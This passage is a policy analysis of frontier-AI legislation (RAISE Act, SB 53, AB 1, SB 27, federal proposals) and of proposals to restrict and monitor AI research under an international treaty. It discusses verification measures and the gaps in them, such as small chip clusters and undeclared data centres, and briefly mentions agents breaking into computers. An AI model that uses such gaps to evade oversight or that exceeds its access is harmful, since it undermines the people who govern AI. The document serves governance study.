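Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to SB 53, including a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and a $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version had no revenue test and instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for their largest models. It also counted some cheaper models trained to imitate a larger one, which an ordinary compute threshold misses. Neither version would cover a start-up with $10 million. Illinois has also taken inspiration from SB 53, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

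### Proposals in Congress and California

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three proposals and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

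These proposals are for frontier AI, so a university group or a hobbyist would probably notice little difference. Small developers have most reason to watch the liability rule, because a start-up's agents can also break into somebody's computer. Legislators might reasonably ask why the victim should have a claim only against a large company.

A different federal draft, the Great American AI Act, could weaken the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that for three years the act would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody has formally introduced the draft.

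California is considering much stricter rules. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdowns. The Governor of California advertises "baseline standards for all AI developers" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Read literally, that could include a company with one employee. The two main bills that followed, AB 1 and SB 27, are narrower. Legislators introduced both on 7 December 2026, and the session does not begin in earnest until 4 January, so neither is close to becoming law.

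AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). AB 1's strictest rules would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office. Those companies would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state. Other developers above 10²⁵ FLOP would have fewer duties but would still have to report critical incidents within 24 hours.

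SB 27 is meant to slow AI development. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start in April 2027. They would apply to developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past twelve months and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The first caps the share of its compute that a company can use for frontier research. The second makes a company wait after finishing a new model before using that model to speed up its own research. The bill doesn't yet give the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

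These limits wouldn't apply to small developers, but the bill could still change what they do. A start-up could use a large laboratory's newest model for AI research immediately, while the laboratory that built it had to wait. The start-up's compute wouldn't count towards the laboratory's cap either. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, worry that large companies would outsource research to start-ups and still obtain the results.

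Suppose a start-up used a new model to find a better training method and published it. The bill would stop the model's maker from using the model's output to improve its training during the waiting period, but it may be hard to decide whether a paper by an independent company counts as the model's output. If it doesn't, independent research would become more valuable to the large laboratories at a time when they had less compute for their own.

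The table below applies all these measures to three small developers. The academic group uses about 10²² FLOP, as Chen's did, and the lone researcher uses about 10²¹, as Vergnes did. The start-up spends its whole $10 million on one run. That money would buy between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the prices Magic and Vergnes paid.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Academic group | Lone researcher | Start-up with $10 million |
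|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force | no | no | basic duties if it offers the model in the EU; strictest duties if the run passes 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 | in force | no | no | no |
| New York's RAISE Act | signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | no | no | no |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | not law | very unlikely | very unlikely | unlikely |
| California's AB 1 | introduced | no | no | lighter duties if the run passes 10²⁵ |
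| California's SB 27 | introduced | no | no | no |

### Strong models below the threshold

The American thresholds missed important models almost immediately. When SB 53 became law, outside analysts thought only a few models had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). DeepSeek's latest models were below that threshold, even though they were among the strongest open-weight models and a US government test had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

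The clearest evidence is Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan wrote that some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had usually guessed higher compute figures. backslashN added that, according to an Anthropic researcher, the figure included reinforcement learning, a compute-heavy second stage of training. A commenter guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had probably passed 10²⁶ and that several versions of Opus, the next tier down, had not.

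If that guess is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a company, because one model above the threshold is enough. But the law requires a published report only for new models above the threshold. Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold that outperformed everything its rivals sold a year earlier, and SB 53 would not require a safety report on it. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less cooperative company might not.

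If the large laboratories can stay under a threshold, smaller developers are even less likely to reach it. Magic's largest training run used about a sixtieth of the compute set as California's threshold, and Mirendil-Base probably used less than a twentieth. Neither company would have any duties under SB 53, even if its next model were better than Anthropic's. The problem will grow as models need less compute to reach a given ability.

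### Where else to draw the line

Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy. Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, and AB 1 and SB 27 use the same figure. That threshold would bring most of the models that worry legislators back under the law and exempt nearly all independent research.

Lifland and colleagues doubt that the waiting period would stay effective. They think methods are improving so fast that a new model below 10²⁵ FLOP, which SB 27 exempts, could soon beat the older, larger models that companies would still be free to use. A company could then avoid the waiting period by doing its research with the smaller model. They want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

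Legislators could keep lowering the threshold instead, but each reduction would bring in a different kind of developer. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover Magic. At 10²³, the law would also cover Covenant 72B, and officials would have to decide which of about twenty unvetted volunteers was the developer. At 10²², it would cover Chen's group. If legislators started at 10²⁵ and divided by ten every year to keep up with Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, the threshold would fall to 10²² in three years. The law would then cover many harmless academic models, whose developers would have no compliance staff.

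A test based on research spending would cover a company that spends $1 billion a year, however efficiently it trains its models, and no university group spends close to that much. Spending is also a better test than revenue for young companies. Mirendil raised $200 million before it had a product, so it could spend heavily on research without meeting SB 53's revenue test.

SB 27 counts only research spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies to exploit this by moving work to smaller models. A spending test would also miss a small group that makes an important discovery with little money. For independent researchers, a spending test is the most comfortable remedy and reveals the least about their work.

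Testing what models can do would address the danger more directly. Chayes and colleagues argued that no single number is adequate, and that legislators should be able to replace a measure as well as update its value. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that California's Department of Technology could recommend criteria based on capabilities. Such criteria would cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, whether the model cost $1,000 or $1 billion.

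A capability threshold would be the hardest remedy for small developers. A graduate student could start training a model with no legal duties and finish with a long list of them. Tests for dangerous biological or hacking skills need experts, and some are expensive. A developer might also avoid testing a model so as not to find out that the law applied. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can predict this much better with a compute threshold than with a capability threshold. Outsiders can test a released model's capabilities, but they often have to guess how much compute was used to train it, and they guessed wrong for Claude.

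The EU's system reduces the burden on small developers by letting a scientific panel issue an alert about a particular model, so other small developers don't have to prove that theirs are safe. The panel can only issue alerts about models it knows about.

Another possible measure is a model's loss at the end of pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, since it doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning.

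Small developers can measure loss cheaply. A law based on loss would also account for better methods, because a more efficient training run reaches a lower loss with the same compute. But the NanoGPT speedrun showed that a lookup table can improve loss far more than it improves a model's general abilities. Such a law would also require everyone to measure loss on the same secret text. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing voluntary limits for a few companies, and nobody has worked out how to apply them to thousands of hobbyists.

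Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are crude, but value them for protecting small developers. A student can tell in a minute, without hiring a lawyer, that a model is a thousand times too small for SB 53 to apply. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the new Californian bills a gift to the large laboratories, and replies that the bills seriously restrict only those laboratories. That is a fair description of AB 1 and SB 27, but it would be less true of a capability test that applied to everyone, because a start-up with $10 million can't afford a testing department as a large laboratory can.

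The strongest practical case is for requiring routine reports only from developers above a compute or spending threshold, with a power like the EU's to add exceptional models below it. This would keep the paperwork with companies that can afford it. It would work well as long as dangerous models still need a lot of compute, or at least a lot of money. That may not last, because Byrnes estimates that training a human-level system with a brain-like learning algorithm could take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the amount at which even the EU's basic duties begin.

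## Could research itself be monitored?

If training methods keep improving, governments that rely on compute thresholds will have to lower them until they cover ordinary computers. Some people therefore argue that governments may need to monitor or restrict research as well as large training runs.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He classes better training methods as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make the world forget a method. He doesn't call for an immediate halt, but he thinks a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants an international ban on building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Most of the people who have worked out research restrictions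 in detail also want such a ban, so most of the proposals below come from its supporters.

### How soon a threshold could fail

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The lower figure comes from Ho and others (2024), which studied models released between 2012 and 2023. The higher one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how steeply the line fell.

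Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Vergnes's $998 run used 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 67,000 times less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the capability comes within reach of a run like his after

ln(67,000) / ln(r) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the estimate comes from | Years until 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough | Years until $998 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
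| 3-fold | Ho and others, 2024 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The last column is a little lower because a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, a trend Barnett used in his earlier study of 36 training methods. The starting point matters too. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If one took 10²⁵, hobbyists would reach its level in about eight years at 3-fold a year, five at 6-fold and two at 60-fold.

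The arithmetic makes these dates look much more certain than they are. MIRI's figure of 60 is an average that depends on subjective weights for capability levels. The median line gave 16, and the post's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% chance of falling between 2 and 200. The models that catch up with the least compute may also, like DistilBERT, have learned from larger ones.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason for doubt. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, they should have become about a million times as efficient over that period, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Better data may explain much of the difference. Scale may explain much of the rest, which would be a serious problem for the extrapolation because gains measured in large models may not appear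 in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20. At that pace, closing the gap would take 37 years. Vergnes's run used far more compute than that, so the right figure for hobbyists is probably somewhere between these extremes.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 paper, points out that secrecy could also matter: small developers may catch up much more slowly if the leading companies don't share their best methods. They would still catch up eventually, as long as the field as a whole shared some progress. No one knows whether a model trained with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP could ever do what today's best models do, since some abilities may require a minimum amount of compute. Even so, the calculation shows that a fixed threshold could fail within a few years under assumptions that serious researchers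 hold.

### What a ban would cover

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitored those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university group might own that many.

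These limits are far stricter than any existing law. Vergnes could still train his model freely, but Magic's largest run would be illegal. Chen's group would need permission for Puro-2B, a $6,900 model trained with up to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the process would be burdensome for such a small project. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), permission requires reporting the code, the data and the expected compute, and getting approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

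Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it here. The first is that methods steadily improve. If they improve 3-fold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection, and if they improve 60-fold, within eight months. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which the team thinks may be impossible and would certainly be wrong. The second reason is that progress can jump without warning. An earlier estimate by Ho and others put the gain from the Transformer at a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the 3-fold rate. The third is that somebody might develop AI in a completely different way that needs little compute, as Byrnes expects.

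The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways of training a dangerous model outside monitored facilities, for instance by spreading the work over many places
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chip designs

Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. An international body would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under review, and prohibited research, which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. The body could revise these categories as the field changed.

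It isn't clear how much independent research this would cover. The treaty's text refers to methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, which describes Razied's hypothetical 10,000-fold improvement but probably not Muon's much smaller gain. But according to the commentary on the same article, the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. On that reading, the whole NanoGPT speedrun, a popular hobby, would be illegal. Many small gains can add up to a large one, so a ban on only large improvements would still allow the slow improvement that Scher and colleagues want to stop.

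One part of the draft would help a worried researcher by requiring each country to set up a secure way for people to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. This is close to the office that D𝜋's reader was looking for, though the office would belong to an agency that could also punish people for deliberate research.

### Who would be monitored, and how

The number of people a government would need to watch depends on where it draws the line. Scher and colleagues collect several rough figures:

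| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands of people as a reasonable overall estimate. That would include most people who have advanced the field, but probably not D𝜋, who worked in isolation, or the fourteen-year-old behind Stentor3, neither of whom worked at an AI company. To cover all independent researchers, a government would have to start from the last row of the table.

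Scher lists 28 measures that could give countries confidence in each other's compliance, though he notes that five, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects. He thinks the most useful of these are ordinary intelligence work and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants.

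Another twelve measures are for known organisations. Resident inspectors could work inside them, as they have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit their papers for review before publication. An AI system could check an organisation's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see commercial secrets.

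The remaining measures concern chips and the spread of knowledge. The most interesting is to check large training runs for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret group might find a better method using a few chips, but it would usually need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors reviewed the code on all large clusters, the group would have trouble using the method there.

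The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a simpler model for monitoring published research. It systematically reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI.

### The estimate of 1 to 10%

Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and gives no calculation. He assumes that the research would be a crime, perhaps with prison sentences, and that people would believe the authorities could catch them. He also assumes that the research would carry a stigma and that investors would stop funding it.

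Some of these assumptions fit the large laboratories better than hobbyists. OpenAI could not hire thousands of engineers to do something illegal. Someone who spends $1,000 of their own money has no investors to lose, although most hobbyists would presumably stop if the research became illegal. Scher expects that the few who continued would make slow progress or find a new approach, if they achieved anything at all.

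Cutting research effort doesn't necessarily slow progress in proportion, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. As an illustration, if progress is 6-fold a year, the gap between 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would close in 6.2 years. Cutting effort to 10% would extend this to 62 years if progress is proportional to effort, but to about 20 years if it depends on the square root of effort. If progress starts at 60-fold a year, the square-root rule gives less than nine years. A ban might therefore delay progress by several years to several decades, even if Scher is right about effort.

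His estimate also makes most sense when people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. At Mirendil, agents have already written more than 99% of the code for a large model. A government can interview a researcher or offer them another job, but copies of a capable model can work wherever there are chips to run them. Scher does point out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people.

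Monitoring would have large gaps even if people did all the research. About half the methods in Barnett's earlier study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Countries might refuse inspections of military sites, and researchers might move to countries outside the agreement. Undeclared data centres worry Scher most, because they could supply the compute for both experiments and AI systems that do research.

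Limits on compute could make the problem harder. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting shortage might steer people towards methods for small training runs, which are the hardest to control with a threshold. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow progress overall, since researchers would have trouble discovering methods that work only at scale. Both could be true, with fewer advances in total but more of them within reach of small groups.

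### Watching without restricting

Governments could learn a lot about AI research without banning any of it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously measure AI progress using papers, benchmarks and other open data. Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark at Anthropic. They argued that facial recognition and fake video had surprised governments even though researchers had worked on both in public for years.

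Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials first look for topics attracting more papers, then track scores on the main benchmarks in those topics. Officials would also record how much compute each result had needed, to help them learn where progress depends on compute. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to employ their own experts and keep control of the data, because they expected that private companies would otherwise fund measurements that served the companies' own interests. They didn't want officials to have special access to companies' secrets.

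Governments have built part of what monitoring research would require. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States employ people who can test advanced models, and the EU has a scientific panel that can issue alerts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public observatory with data on AI research and investment by country. These bodies mostly look at finished models or broad trends, and none appears to systematically test new training methods from small groups.

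An observatory could do that cheaply. The three-size test described earlier costs less than $600 in compute per method, so testing 1,000 methods a year would cost under $600,000 plus salaries. A government could also run its own version of the NanoGPT speedrun with secret test text and limits on stored data, so that a giant lookup table wouldn't win. The US standards agency NIST has tested on this scale before, evaluating more than 100 facial-recognition systems for a single report in 2019.

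The observatory would have to decide what to publish. If it announced that an obscure method worked unusually well, the large laboratories would quickly try it. It could instead publish the overall trend and tell the inventor privately, but then the public would have to trust its judgement. It would also miss any work that people kept to themselves. The usual answer is mandatory disclosure. Barnett wants developers to report incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' capabilities, with protection for whistleblowers, but those rules would mostly apply to companies.

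Funding gives governments and companies another way to reach small groups. Leahy and the two Brown students trained their copies of GPT-2 on chips that Google provided for free. A funder could require recipients to answer a few questions about risk, or to get a second opinion before releasing a method that cuts training compute by more than an agreed factor. Scher and colleagues think even a full ban could begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

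Cloud companies could add similar conditions for paying customers. Barnett would go further and restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they would rent them from large data centres instead. Vergnes already rents, so this would change little for him, but the company he rents from would have more power over what he could do. Conditions on grants and free credits are milder because people can decline the money, but they would not apply to someone like D𝜋, who paid for everything himself.

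### Free speech and free inquiry

A ban on publishing research would face a serious legal challenge in the United States. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, meaning that the government prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, which it failed to do in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

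Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, since people write them and discuss them with each other, but not the trained parameters, which nobody can read. A hobbyist who published a training method would therefore have a better case than one who published a finished model. Rules that require a licence to release a model would also be easier to defend, provided they had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. University research would get stronger protection than company research.

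Supporters of restrictions can reply that free speech has never been absolute and that a method with catastrophic consequences would meet the test. But Mark and Scher concede that there is no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even one that threatens everyone. The government would need strong evidence, and presenting it in open court might reveal the method. The critics have a much stronger argument when it comes to ordinary improvements in efficiency.

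### Surveillance

Interviewing tens of thousands of people about their work and tracking their jobs would be a big intrusion, and some of the 28 measures go much further, including monitoring software on work computers, lie detectors and sting operations. A government could use the same powers against political opponents. Scher acknowledges this risk, along with the danger that well-meaning officials would suppress harmless research.

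Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They also see restrictions on research as a way to avoid searching people's homes for computers later. These arguments are strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but others would definitely lose some privacy to prevent something they consider unlikely. Limiting who can see the information would reduce the harm, and code review by an AI system is less intrusive than an inspector reading everything. Neither measure solves the basic problem that a powerful agency would decide which ideas people may study.

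### Safety research

A ban could also stop some of the work meant to make AI safe, because the same result often helps make AI both safer and more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Soares expects that interpretability research will eventually make AI more capable too.

The draft treaty would allow controlled research under review, and its international body could approve special training runs for safety. Supporters also think a long pause would help safety research overall by giving it time to catch up. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban only after the field has been solving alignment problems for years. That is reasonable if reviewers can distinguish safety work from work on capabilities. If they can't, cautious reviewers might block safety work, and researchers outside the large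 institutions would probably find it hardest to get permission.

### Countries that do not join

Countries outside the agreement could continue while everyone else stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping others, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues would therefore press every country to join, using chip export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

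This answer works better for large data centres than for research. Export controls can keep thousands of chips out of a country, but Barnett concluded in an earlier study that American controls were unlikely to slow the development of new methods in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for the experiments. Military force would be an extreme way to stop a few people with a small cluster, and governments might not know whom to target. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist today, so they propose smaller first steps, such as sharing information.

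### Nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

Nuclear physics provides the best precedents for restricting research. In 1940, before the American government imposed secrecy, the physicist Leo Szilard and others began to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would slow neutrons very well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By withholding papers voluntarily, a small group of scientists may have seriously held back the German programme.

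After the war, Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even in private research. Mark and Scher note that nine countries are confirmed to have nuclear weapons today, and that there have been no widely publicised reports of a private group having one. Secrecy is only part of the reason, because a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make, whereas anyone can rent the chips needed for a training method. The nuclear precedent therefore supports controlling chips more than controlling ideas. The secrecy also helped reveal the American project, because Flyorov guessed that it existed when the papers stopped.

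The rule about nuclear secrets has come before a court once, in 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Both sides could claim a victory, but the case showed that an order against one publisher may not keep a secret.

Supporters can also cite a gentler example, an international centre that from 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they wouldn't need to sell their skills. A similar programme might appeal to AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban, but it would be expensive and would depend on knowing who they are.

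The history of cryptography mostly supports the critics. Until 1996, American law treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, sued because he couldn't freely publish or teach it. A federal court agreed that his program was a form of speech, although the case never reached the Supreme Court. Encryption spread anyway and now protects banking and private messages, benefits that a stricter ban could have delayed. Supporters can still point to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which officials have blocked publication of hundreds of cryptography patents.

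The NSA's reported reaction to the cryptography findings of December 2026 shows a quicker and less formal kind of control. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency asked both companies to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the effort to a secret regulatory regime. Barrett reported that the NSA disputes having asked for a pause. If the accounts are right, a government can restrain research without passing a law, at least when two companies do most of it. An informal request would be no use against thousands of strangers working at home. It also leaves nothing for a court to review, which should worry people who care about free inquiry.

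Biology supports a middle position. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for new techniques that combined DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly infectious organisms. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it later relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared. The scientists kept control of the details, and the restrictions could change with the evidence. But most of them worked in laboratories that depended on public money, as Chen's group does but Vergnes does not.
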